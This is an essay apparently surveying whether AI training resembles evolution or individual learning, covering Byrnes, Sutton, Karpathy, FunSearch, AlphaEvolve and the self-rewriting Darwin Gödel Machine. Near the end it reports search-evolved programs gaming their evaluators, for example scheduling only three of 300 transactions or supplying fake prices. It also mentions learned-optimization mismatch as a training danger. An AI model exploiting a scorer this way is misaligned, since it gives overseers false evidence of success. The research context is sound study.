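Comparing evolutionary search with gradient descent leaves open what gradient descent itself corresponds to in biology. Training an AI system could resemble the evolution of a species, or it could resemble the education of one child. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued for the second comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can come to understand new subjects about as well as people can. Byrnes defined the analogy he was rejecting by three ingredients:

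1. People write an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, that searches automatically for an inner algorithm.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, so people may look at the result without knowing how it works.
3. The inner algorithm is the AGI. It can answer questions after the search has stopped, just as people can solve problems without waiting for natural selection to improve their descendants.

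Byrnes thought AGI might well have two of these ingredients, but not all three. If engineers designed a system themselves and let a computer tune the number of layers, the second ingredient would be missing. The third would be missing if the system had to keep learning in order to think, as Byrnes believes people do. Someone who spends ten minutes on a hard problem learns things in the first five minutes that they need in the next five.

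In his preferred analogy, the genome corresponds to source code, learning within a lifetime to training, and evolution to the engineers who write the code.

| In biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers writing and revising code |
| Genome | The trained network | The source code |
| Learning within a lifetime | What the network picks up while people use it | Training |
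| An adult's behaviour | The network's behaviour after that | The trained network's behaviour |

Whether training is compared to evolution or to a single lifetime affects how large the engineers' task looks. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years, while her evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP. If training is like a lifetime, engineers need far less computation, but they have to come up with the design themselves.

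### How engineers have worked in the past

Byrnes starts from the history of engineering and, like Moravec, points to flight, which engineers achieved without breeding generations of flying machines. The same is true of walking robots and of research on artificial photosynthesis, except for narrow questions such as which molecule to put in a particular place.

These examples come from fields in which people could work out the principles. In image recognition, engineers tried for decades to write the rules by hand, and systems that learned from examples did better. Byrnes accepts this and proposes that automated search suits algorithms that take little compute to run but are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier can run thousands of times a second, and it has to contain details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer,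 but it rests on a few simple principles, for instance that things seen before are likely to turn up again. Byrnes therefore thinks people should design the learning algorithm and use it to find the classifier. He adds that people invented every well-known learning algorithm.

He also argues that an outer loop around slow learning would take too long. A child needs years to acquire common sense, and he guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months. If each run took a month, a ten-year project could make 120 runs one after another. If each run showed only whether the latest change helped, the project would gain at most 120 bits of information. The program that searched for a hidden string needed about 450 tries to find 100 bits, and a new learning algorithm takes far more than 100 bits to write down. Programmers would instead inspect each result and work out what to change,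 as Turing expected the teacher of his child machines to do.

This calculation assumes that a candidate has to learn everything before anyone can score it. Researchers often compare designs on small networks and short tasks, then use the best ones at a larger scale. That makes the outer loop much faster, but what helps a small network may not help a large one.

### Learning rules that machines discovered

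Byrnes knew of research on meta-learning, in which a computer improves a learning algorithm automatically. He thought it only adjusted algorithms that people had designed, and that any exceptions had not led to state-of-the-art results. There were already exceptions when he wrote. AutoML-Zero had rediscovered gradient descent in 2020. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) searched for formulas that tell an agent what error to reduce, and rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a method in which an agent corrects its earlier predictions of reward using its later ones. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) let a computer find both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. They trained this rule only on toy problems, but report that it generalised effectively to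 Atari games, where it reached "non-trivial performance".

Five years later a group at Google DeepMind produced a much stronger rule with a method called DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe on their project page. Each agent chooses actions and outputs extra numbers that have no meaning at the start. A second network, the meta-network, takes the agent's outputs and rewards as input and determines how the agent should change. The meta-network begins with random parameters, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. Many agents learn in separate environments with the same meta-network. The computer measures how well they do, calculates how a change to the meta-network would have affected their performance, and adjusts the meta-network accordingly. The extra numbers gradually come to predict useful things, such as an approaching large reward.

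The researchers discovered one rule on 57 Atari games, and it also worked on two collections of unseen games. A second rule, discovered on 103 environments, worked on further unseen games, including NetHack. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and that results improved with more varied environments.

This is good evidence against the claim that only people can invent competitive learning algorithms. It does not show that evolutionary search is the way to find them, because a gradient guides DiscoRL's outer loop. People also chose the structure of the agents and of the meta-network, and the agents learned games, which takes far less time than acquiring common sense. Byrnes's point about the resources slow learning requires therefore still applies to the systems he was writing about.

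### Large language models and the three ingredients

Large language models fit the evolution analogy better than Byrnes expected AGI to. Gradient descent searches for their parameters. People choose the network's layout and the training text, but nobody writes the procedures the network uses to translate a sentence or find a bug, and researchers understand only parts of those procedures. The parameters normally stay fixed while people use the model, so the outer algorithm, gradient descent, is no longer running.

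Byrnes gave two reasons to doubt that a search could produce a system that starts out knowing a lot and can also keep learning by itself. First, the more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn. If the task is to answer questions about a biology textbook, for example, training may put the textbook's contents into the system. Second, the search would have to solve the central problem twice, because gradient descent must build up understanding during training and also find a different algorithm that can do so after training.

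Yet language models do learn from what they read while in use, an ability called in-context learning. A model that sees an invented word in a few sentences can often use it correctly in the next. Training on ordinary text strengthens this ability because most documents contain names, facts and conventions that appear nowhere else. A model that learns from the first page predicts the second page better, however much it already knows. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled a study in which a network learned to fit a straight line to pairs of numbers in its input. The researchers found that the network's internal steps resembled gradient descent, so training by gradient descent may have produced a small version of the same algorithm inside the network.

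In-context learning lasts only as long as the text stays within the model's context window. Byrnes made this objection to GPT-3. Newer models can take in more text and save notes for themselves, but their parameters still don't change as they work. If AGI needs such changes, he was right that the third ingredient is missing. He allowed that later GPT models might lead to AGI, but expected them to do so by continuing to learn.

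He also predicted that a network that had to invent its own way of sorting a list or storing data would do it very inefficiently, because networks compute mostly by multiplying matrices. A human-written program could be many times faster. Doing these tasks inside the network is still inefficient, but this matters less now that a model can write a sorting program and run it on ordinary hardware.

### Generations and training steps

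Evolution had far more time than any engineer. Life on Earth has had up to 10^14 generations, according to an estimate used by Chatterjee and colleagues. About 240,000 human generations fit into the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, according to Patel. If each training step used ten million tokens, that would be 1.5 million steps. How much this difference matters depends on how much information each generation or step can provide.

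The physicist David MacKay calculated this for evolution in his 2003 textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, and its fitness is the number of correct bits, as in the easy version of the hidden-string problem. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. The fraction of correct bits is f, and δ is the amount by which f exceeds one half.

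Without sex, each offspring is a copy of its parent with k flipped bits on average. Most bits are already right, so the flips lower the average score by 2δk. But they also spread the scores out by about √k, and keeping the better half raises the average by roughly that amount. The gain per generation is therefore

√k − 2δk, which is at most 1/(8δ).

When three quarters of the bits are right, the best mutation rate is one flip per offspring, and the population gains half a bit per generation.

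With sex, a child gets each bit from one parent or the other. The parents have different mistakes, so their children vary widely, but mixing the parents' bits does not lower the average score as mutation does. MacKay found a gain per generation of about

0.62 × √(f × (1 − f) × G).

For a genome of 100 million bits, three quarters of which are right, this is about 2,700 bits. Going from half right to entirely right takes about 25,000 generations with sexual reproduction and about 100 million without it.

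These figures are for a very favourable case, in which every bit contributes separately to fitness and the population is large enough that no useful bit dies out by chance. The genetic algorithm that Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested lost much of this advantage because wrong bits spread along with right ones. Sex would not help at all on the flat landscape of a parity function.

Patel offers a comparable number for training. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 can store at most about 0.07 bits per token of training data, or 700,000 bits for a step of ten million tokens. The comparison is rough, since much of a network's storage holds nothing useful. Still, a training step takes seconds and can add far more information than a generation of evolution, so evolution's much longer running time is a smaller obstacle than it seems. This advantage depends on gradients. An outer loop that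 takes a month to produce a single score gains about as little information per round as an asexual population does per generation, and it gets far fewer rounds.

### What fits into a genome

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the whole genome holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, compares this with the brain, which has about 10^11 neurons and at least 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. Identifying the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is a little more than 10^11. A list of all 10^14 connections would therefore need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing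 a brain instead of a full list of its connections. Zador calls this constraint a "genomic bottleneck".

Byrnes uses similar figures to argue that almost everything a person knows comes from learning within their lifetime. He later added a correction, because a brain stores less information than its number of synapses suggests. If the synapses formed a perfectly regular grid, a short rule would describe them all and they would hold almost no information. He thinks his conclusion still holds even with a very cautious allowance for this.

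Zador draws a different lesson from the bottleneck. Compact rules can produce a great deal of behaviour, and he argues that most of what animals do is innate. Spiders hunt soon after they hatch, and a foal walks within hours. He also thinks animals learn quickly because they are born with brains suited to what they have to learn. The two positions can both be true, because evolution supplies many skills and a strong capacity to learn but very little detailed content; no genome contains a vocabulary or the layout of a town, for example.

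Evolution's result fits into less than a gigabyte, but a short program can still be very hard to find, as the all-or-nothing string showed. The genome is also short partly because it relies on a living cell to read it and on chemistry to fold the proteins. Engineers may need to write out some of what DNA leaves to its surroundings, so their task is different, and it is hard to tell whether the genome's small size makes it easier.

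The bottleneck was also useful because it made brains learn about the world instead of inheriting encyclopaedic knowledge through DNA. A large network has room to memorise. Karpathy suspects that memorised knowledge holds present models back because they rely on it when given something unlike their training data. He would like to remove some of it and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", the part that solves problems.

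### Whether pretraining plays evolution's part

In 2025 two researchers disagreed about the value of pretraining, a language model's initial training on text. In *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested to Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, that imitating text gives a model a good prior, a set of reasonable first guesses that lets it get some answers right so that it can then learn from rewards.

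Sutton rejected this. He argued that prior knowledge has to be a first guess about some truth, and that a language model has no goal that would make one reply right and another wrong. He also said that animals don't learn from examples of correct behaviour. He pointed to infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how, and to squirrels, which learn about the world without going to school. Sutton denied Patel's suggestion that children begin by imitating adults. He later agreed that people pass on cultural skills by imitation, but called this a small addition to trial and error.

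Karpathy, not Sutton, compared pretraining with evolution. He did so in an interview a few weeks after Sutton's, in reply to Sutton's view that AI should learn from experience as animals do. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution built in the ability, which the zebra can't have learned by trial and error. Karpathy said engineers can't rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate documents from the internet, which gives them a starting point that already has knowledge and intelligence. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution" and the resulting systems "ghosts", as opposed to animals.

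Patel objected that evolution passes on an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining passes on the knowledge itself. He put human DNA at three gigabytes, which assumes one byte per letter, but his argument would also hold for a more compact encoding. Karpathy largely agreed, but added that during pretraining a network that predicts text both picks up facts and develops procedures for learning in context.

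Karpathy's experience supports the idea that pretraining solves a problem that evolution solved for animals. Years earlier, at OpenAI, he worked on agents that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. Without pretraining, they pressed keys at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn. Agents built on language models can now do such work, although Karpathy still found them lacking in 2025. This counts against Sutton's claim that imitation can't provide a useful prior. A developer can add the goal later by rewarding correct answers, and pretraining helps because some of the model's guesses are already correct.

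Sutton accepts that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but he thinks learning how the physical world responds to one's actions is different. He also grants that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle. In practice, he says, researchers who did so became attached to it, and their methods lost to ones that rely on experience and computation. He predicts that such methods will also replace language models, and the present success of language models doesn't refute that prediction.

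### Choosing a score

Shulman and Bostrom noted that natural selection was not directed at intelligence. Large brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Engineers can reward the abilities they want without penalising energy use, and they can choose a score that rises in small steps.

Predicting text provides a score that gives credit even to barely intelligent programs. A network's score improves a little when it learns which words are common, a little more when its grammar gets better, and more again when it can follow an argument or add two numbers. Nobody had to define intelligence or write a test for each stage. Such a score had looked very hard to write, but for a wide range of abilities engineers found one in text that people had already produced. This makes the engineers' task much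 easier than evolving intelligence was.

But the training score rewards predicting what people write, including their mistakes, and engineers usually want something else. They can reward a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. Patel gave Sutton the harder example of running a company, where the result may take ten years to arrive. Sutton's answer was temporal-difference learning. A chess program learns to estimate its chance of winning, so a move that captures a piece and raises the estimate is rewarded at once, before the game ends. Similarly, someone starting a company can feel encouraged by each sign of progress. Natural selection has no such estimate, since a mutation gets no credit for advantages that might come in later generations. Temporal-difference learning still needs enough experience to make its estimates accurate, and nobody can start the thousands of companies that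 would provide it.

Evolution also had the advantage that it could not produce the wrong thing. Any organism that reproduced was a success, whereas an engineer who wants a reliable assistant can fail by building a clever system that does something else. Even a well-chosen training score may not prevent this, since natural selection favoured reproduction yet produced people who use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Byrnes cites as perhaps the most explicit use of the evolution analogy, treats such mismatches as a general danger of training. Engineers can make progress towards intelligence more easily than evolution did, but they have the harder job of producing a particular kind of intelligence.

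### What evolution had for free

Nature already provided the conditions in which evolution tested organisms. Physics determined the consequences of everything an animal did, bodies grew from food, and each species supplied challenges for its competitors. An engineer who wants a machine to learn in the physical world must either simulate that world or use robots, which wear out and can't move faster than real time. Sempere thought earlier estimates had left out the computation needed for the simulation.

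A better simulator may not be enough. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes Sutton's "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its knowledge. For physical skills, the lack of a ready-made world therefore makes the engineers' task harder. It matters much less in mathematics, programming and board games, where a computer can apply the rules exactly. In a game, engineers can even get competitors easily. DeepMind's AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did.

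Engineers also have resources that evolution lacked, above all human text, which records the results of what Turing called cultural search. In his conversation with Sutton, Patel described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on traditional skills such as Arctic seal hunting. Nobody could work out every step alone, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, so each generation copied its elders and made small improvements. Byrnes points out that this process was hard to start, since early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas if no one listened, or by listening if no one shared. An AI system begins with the whole record. However, the supply of text is limited, and Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake those that depend on it.

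Besides gradients, engineers have foresight. They can make a design worse for a year because they expect it to end up better, while natural selection would eliminate the intermediate stages. They can also move a good part from one design to another. A programmer who reads about a better kind of layer can add it to an unrelated network the same day. Octopuses have no blind spot, because their nerve fibres leave from behind the retina, but vertebrates cannot acquire this arrangement from them.

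Digital systems have the further advantage that they can be copied. Sutton noted that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas a digital system could learn once and then serve as the starting point for the next. He thought that not having to start over would matter more than learning from people. He also warned that a system that absorbs what its copies have learned might take in something that damages it.

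### Whether engineers can copy a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is impossible, whatever advantages developers have over evolution, because brains and their environments are complex systems. Such systems can gain new parts and new kinds of interaction, and their boundaries with their surroundings shift. A supply of energy keeps them away from equilibrium, and tiny initial differences can lead to large ones later. Landgrebe and Smith think no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough. Since an AI system is a mathematical model, they conclude that it can neither cope with a complex environment as people do nor emulate a brain.

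Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, questions both parts of this conclusion. He argues that people don't predict hurricanes or stock market crashes accurately either, so they can cope only if rough approximations are enough, in which case a computer might cope too. He also doubts that good approximations are always impossible, since NASA has carried out missions to asteroids even though the motion of three bodies under gravity generally has no exact solution.

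On emulation, Simon distinguishes between copying a particular brain and building another system of the same general type. Meteorologists can simulate a typical hurricane, even though nobody can predict exactly where a particular one will reach land. Likewise, a machine with human-level intelligence would have to resemble people only in being intelligent. Simon adds that computers can produce many of the features on Landgrebe and Smith's list, for instance in neural networks during training. Landgrebe and Smith deny that this is enough, because a program can produce output like a complex system's without being one.

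Landgrebe and Smith also assume that engineers cannot build a machine to meet a requirement without a mathematical model that predicts what it will do. Evolution produced intelligence without a model of it. Developers trained language models by scoring the results, and could not predict in detail what the models would be able to do. Landgrebe and Smith deny that these systems are intelligent, but the example still shows that people can build something useful by search without first understanding how it will work.

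Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, accept that people can't engineer a brain as a complete system, but argue that they might build something that evolves into one. They imagine an inorganic civilisation that makes simple self-copying cells. Some drift to Earth in frozen matter, and over billions of years their descendants become human beings. By Schulz and Hastings's definition, people would then be intelligent machines. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a machine can't evolve, because its designers fix the range of states it can be in, and that nobody understands evolution well enough to engineer it. In the story, however, the engineers only have to make the first cells, and don't need to understand how natural selection turns them into people. Schulz and Hastings admit that such an outcome is improbable and would take a very long time. Their story supports the possibility of artificial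 intelligence, but gives engineers no reason to think they could achieve it within any period they could plan for.

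## Evolutionary search guided by language models, since 2023

Earlier methods of evolutionary search altered programs at random. Since 2023, researchers have had language models propose the alterations. These models are trained on human text, the main resource that engineers have and evolution lacked. Some of the resulting programs have beaten the best that mathematicians and engineers had produced.

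### How the search works

The systems differ in detail, but most of them repeat the same loop:

1. A database stores programs along with their scores. It starts with a simple program that somebody wrote.
2. The computer picks one or more good programs from the database and puts them in a prompt that asks a language model for a better version.
3. An evaluator, which is usually an ordinary program, runs the new version and scores it.
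4. If the new version works, it goes into the database, where a rule determines how likely it is to appear in later prompts.

The evaluator is the fitness function, and the language model does the mutating.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced such a system, FunSearch, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, each number being 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists lie on a line. In the card game Set, each card is such a list with n = 4, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no valid set. Mathematicians want to find the largest cap set for each n, but they know its size only up to n = 6. For n = 8, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities at about 3^1600, or 10^763.

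FunSearch evolved only the function that sets priorities. The researchers wrote the rest of the program, a skeleton that goes through all 6,561 lists for n = 8 in order of priority and adds each one to a set unless it would complete a line. The search started from a function that gave every list a priority of zero, and each function's score was the size of the finished set. Because the skeleton never completes a line, any priority function that runs produces a valid cap set and earns some credit, so the score was not all-or-nothing.

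Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, labelled in order of their scores, and the model wrote the next one. FunSearch kept several separate populations to preserve variety, and periodically replaced the worse-scoring half of these populations with copies of good programs from the other half. With about a million samples from a model trained on code, it found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any known before. In a related problem, the researchers read one of the evolved functions, noticed that it was highly symmetric, and used the symmetry to improve on the search's result.

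### Mutations from a trained model

Random changes to code usually break it or make no difference, which helps explain the slow progress that Yampolskiy reported. A language model has learned from a lot of working code, so most of its edits at least look like something a programmer might write.

An invented example shows how much a language model can shorten the search. Suppose an improvement needs ten new characters, and the score doesn't change until all ten are right. A search that picks each character at random from 95 printable characters needs about 6 × 10^19 tries on average. A search using a model that gives the right next character a probability of one half each time needs about 1,000.

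A language model can also rewrite several lines consistently, so it can take steps large enough to leave one of Minsky's plateaus while preserving what made the earlier program work. Programmers had tried to provide such changes by writing special mutation rules. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that these rules are hard to design and may miss important features of the problem.

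A language model can also use information other than the score. The prompts in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, can include a program's output, instructions from an expert and relevant scientific papers. Turing expected an experimenter to trace the cause of a weakness and think of a fix, and a model given the output can sometimes do the same. In Valiant's theory, by contrast, the only feedback evolution gets is how well each candidate did overall.

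### AlphaEvolve's results

FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change whole files with hundreds of lines. Because AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples rather than the millions FunSearch needed, each evaluation can take much longer, up to about 100 hours of computing time.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and using it at two levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4 × 4 case. Novikov and colleagues call AlphaEvolve's method the first improvement in 56 years in this setting. Methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but they either worked only in special kinds of arithmetic or couldn't be applied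 repeatedly to larger matrices, where the savings add up. Researchers have since found a version of the 48-multiplication method that avoids complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for multiplication methods by gradient descent, rather than evolving the methods directly. An evolutionary outer loop therefore improved a gradient-based inner loop. A program's score depended on the fewest multiplications it achieved and on how many of its random starts reached that number. Programs that matched the old record more reliably therefore scored higher, even before any program beat it. The winning program came from the original through 15 successive mutations.

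Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent and improved on it on about 20 per cent. Many of the gains were small. For instance, it raised the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to formulate them.

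At Google, AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It also made one operation used to run a model 32 per cent faster, and sped up one of the basic operations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent. The second improvement cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models, so it slightly sped up the training of later versions of the models it runs on.

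Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution contributed to these results by giving the model the same initial program every time, rather than improved versions. They report significantly worse results on both matrix multiplication and the problem of touching spheres, with three runs each. One would expect this if a good program needs 15 successive changes, because a model that always starts from the original would have to make them all in one reply. The test shows that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show that choosing the highest-scoring ones helps, or that the rest of AlphaEvolve is necessary.

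### Comparisons with simpler methods

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) examined those questions using two simpler methods. In independent sampling, the model writes many programs from the task description alone, and the computer keeps the best. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, is given a random selection of those that ran, and writes another batch. This builds on earlier programs without favouring higher-scoring ones.

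Two simple methods, independent sampling and sequential sampling, were compared with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method used the same prompts and had a budget of $20 per problem. Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and tied on two, while independent sampling beat it on two and tied on two. In a separate test on ten hard optimisation problems, where every method wrote 50 programs, both simple methods won on eight.

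These results are weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve because it is closed and Gideoni and colleagues could not rerun it. They also ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem because of the cost. On the problem of touching spheres, both simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, all far short of AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from its search method.

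How people set up a problem often mattered more than which search method they used. On one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three tested methods matched that. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so the search covered a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, a further improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Hints in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve matched its published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with an expert's prompt, but in only one of three with a plain one.

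Most earlier comparisons gave evolutionary search and independent sampling the same number of programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, showed that this gives evolutionary search a much larger token budget. Evolutionary search puts earlier programs in its prompts, and these programs get longer as the search goes on, so each new program uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. They reanalysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks and compared them with 8,000 independent samples per task. The table shows how much higher the best evolved score was, with the range across the three methods.

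| Task | Cost of a proposal relative to a sample | Advantage with equal numbers of programs | Advantage with equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible (the Heilbronn problem) | 6.0 | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% |
| Sending data between cloud regions cheaply | 5.8 | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% |
| Packing circles into a square | 4.6 | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% |
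| Scheduling database transactions | 7.2 | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

An advantage of a few per cent can still be valuable. AlphaEvolve's record for packing 26 circles beat the previous one by less than 0.1 per cent, so a 4 per cent advantage could easily decide whether a result sets a new record. The budgets also favoured sampling. Oved and colleagues had to stop the comparison when they ran out of independent samples. By then, sampling had nearly stopped improving on most tasks while evolution was still getting better, so they describe evolution's advantages as lower bounds.

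Evolution had its clearest advantage on the Heilbronn problem, where Oved and colleagues found that editing good programs keeps producing better ones. Consistent with this, Gideoni and colleagues found that on their version of the problem, sequential sampling, which builds on earlier programs without selecting them by score, matched AlphaEvolve's score of 0.0365, while independent sampling reached only 0.0334.

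Evolutionary search can also help in more practical work, such as writing programs that control mobile networks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) tested this with 64 proposals per run. Repeated prompting improved little after the first few programs, while all three evolutionary versions kept improving. If each method had been given the same number of tokens, prompting would probably have had more attempts, but its progress had already slowed.

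Comparisons between evolutionary systems are just as sensitive to the details. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system beat ShinkaEvolve and another competitor on six of nine problems under matched conditions. But in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved's group found that the ranking of such systems changes with the budget. On one task, the same system ranked last with a single run and first with forty.

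The evidence so far suggests that evolutionary search helps when reaching a good program takes many successive improvements, but that on many tasks most of the performance comes from the language model and the people who set up the problem.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The same kind of search can also work on programs that write programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

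Each candidate in the system was a coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gave it tools and instructions. The first agent could run commands, view files and overwrite them. In each round, the system chose an agent from an archive. Another model studied a task the agent had failed and suggested an improvement, which the agent then added to its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it could still edit code, even when it scored lower than its parent.

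An agent's chance of being chosen was proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c),

where a is the share of tasks it solved and c is its number of working offspring. An agent that solves 20 per cent of tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.047, almost the same as the 0.05 for an agent that solves half the tasks and has nine. The search therefore keeps returning to less successful agents whose descendants might do better.

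Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions of the system with a part removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
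| Always change the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always change the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

An archive evidently helps, since the version that always changed the latest agent hardly improved. But that version is a weak baseline, because it keeps harmful changes as readily as useful ones. Always changing the best agent is a fairer baseline, and the system's advantage over it on Polyglot was eight percentage points, or four of the 50 tasks in the sample. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the system with independent attempts to improve the first agent at equal cost, the comparison that proved so important in mathematics.

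The best agent scored 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, down from 38.0, while the first agent's score barely changed. Part of the best agent's gain was probably luck, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. Gideoni and colleagues found the same problem when they evolved agents for a mathematics competition. Their evolved agents scored more than ten points lower on new questions, and did worse than asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer.

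The search improved the agents' tools and working methods but left the language model inside them unchanged. For example, agents began editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Some of these improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent. But on Polyglot, the evolved agent's advantage with two other models was little more than one percentage point.

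Later systems have changed how the search chooses parents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. Like temporal-difference learning, this gives a candidate credit for progress it makes possible later.

### What this does to the relocation objection

Using language models to propose changes answers part of the relocation objection. Evolving a program requires some way of choosing which changes to try, and random mutation works poorly for code. Language models choose much better, but only because gradient descent has already trained them on what people wrote. The difficulty has moved to training the model, but developers have already done most of that work, and any number of searches can use the same model. Yampolskiy expected an intelligent system to come first and supply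 the fitness function, whereas in these searches the model supplies the mutations and people usually still write the fitness function.

The search also depends on people who understand the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and reward landscapes that led it to valid solutions. This work is worthwhile if it results in a new theorem or a cheaper data centre.

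Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose problems whose solutions are easy to evaluate but hard to find. Easy evaluation does not make these problems tractable in the formal sense. Anyone can quickly check a proposed exact cover, for instance, but finding one is NP-hard. A fast, exact evaluator lets the search test many attempts and discard the model's many mistakes.

Even evaluators that look exact can be wrong, and a search tends to find their errors. In Oved and colleagues' transaction task, the best program scored five times as high as independent sampling because it scheduled only three of the 300 transactions. In the worst run, the 69 best programs all used the same trick. Once the researchers required complete schedules, the advantage fell to 2 per cent. In the cloud task, some programs supplied their own false prices, and the simulator used them to calculate the cost.

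Nobody has a comparable evaluator for general intelligence. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity, but a model grading general intelligence would have to recognise abilities that it may not have, and the search would favour candidates that exploit its mistakes. Novikov and colleagues exclude even tasks that need experiments by hand, although these are much easier to judge than general intelligence.

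Benchmarks for particular abilities are the obvious substitute. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tests is also better at improving itself. There is some evidence that its gains extend beyond a single test, since the agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. But both tests measure programming, so this is little evidence that a search on such benchmarks would produce general intelligence.

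### Systems that set their own tasks

In 2019 Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, proposed a more ambitious solution to the lack of an evaluator. His "AI-generating algorithms" would search for network designs, learning methods and the environments in which systems learn. If such an algorithm can keep inventing suitable environments, nobody has to write a single overall test for general intelligence. Biological evolution needed no such test either, because competing species kept creating new challenges.

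The proposal belongs to research on open-endedness, which began in the field of artificial life with attempts to reproduce the way evolution keeps producing new things. Zhang and colleagues cite one definition, under which a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both new and learnable. This excludes random noise, because an observer can't learn anything from it, and systems that repeat themselves, because an observer soon has nothing left to learn from them.

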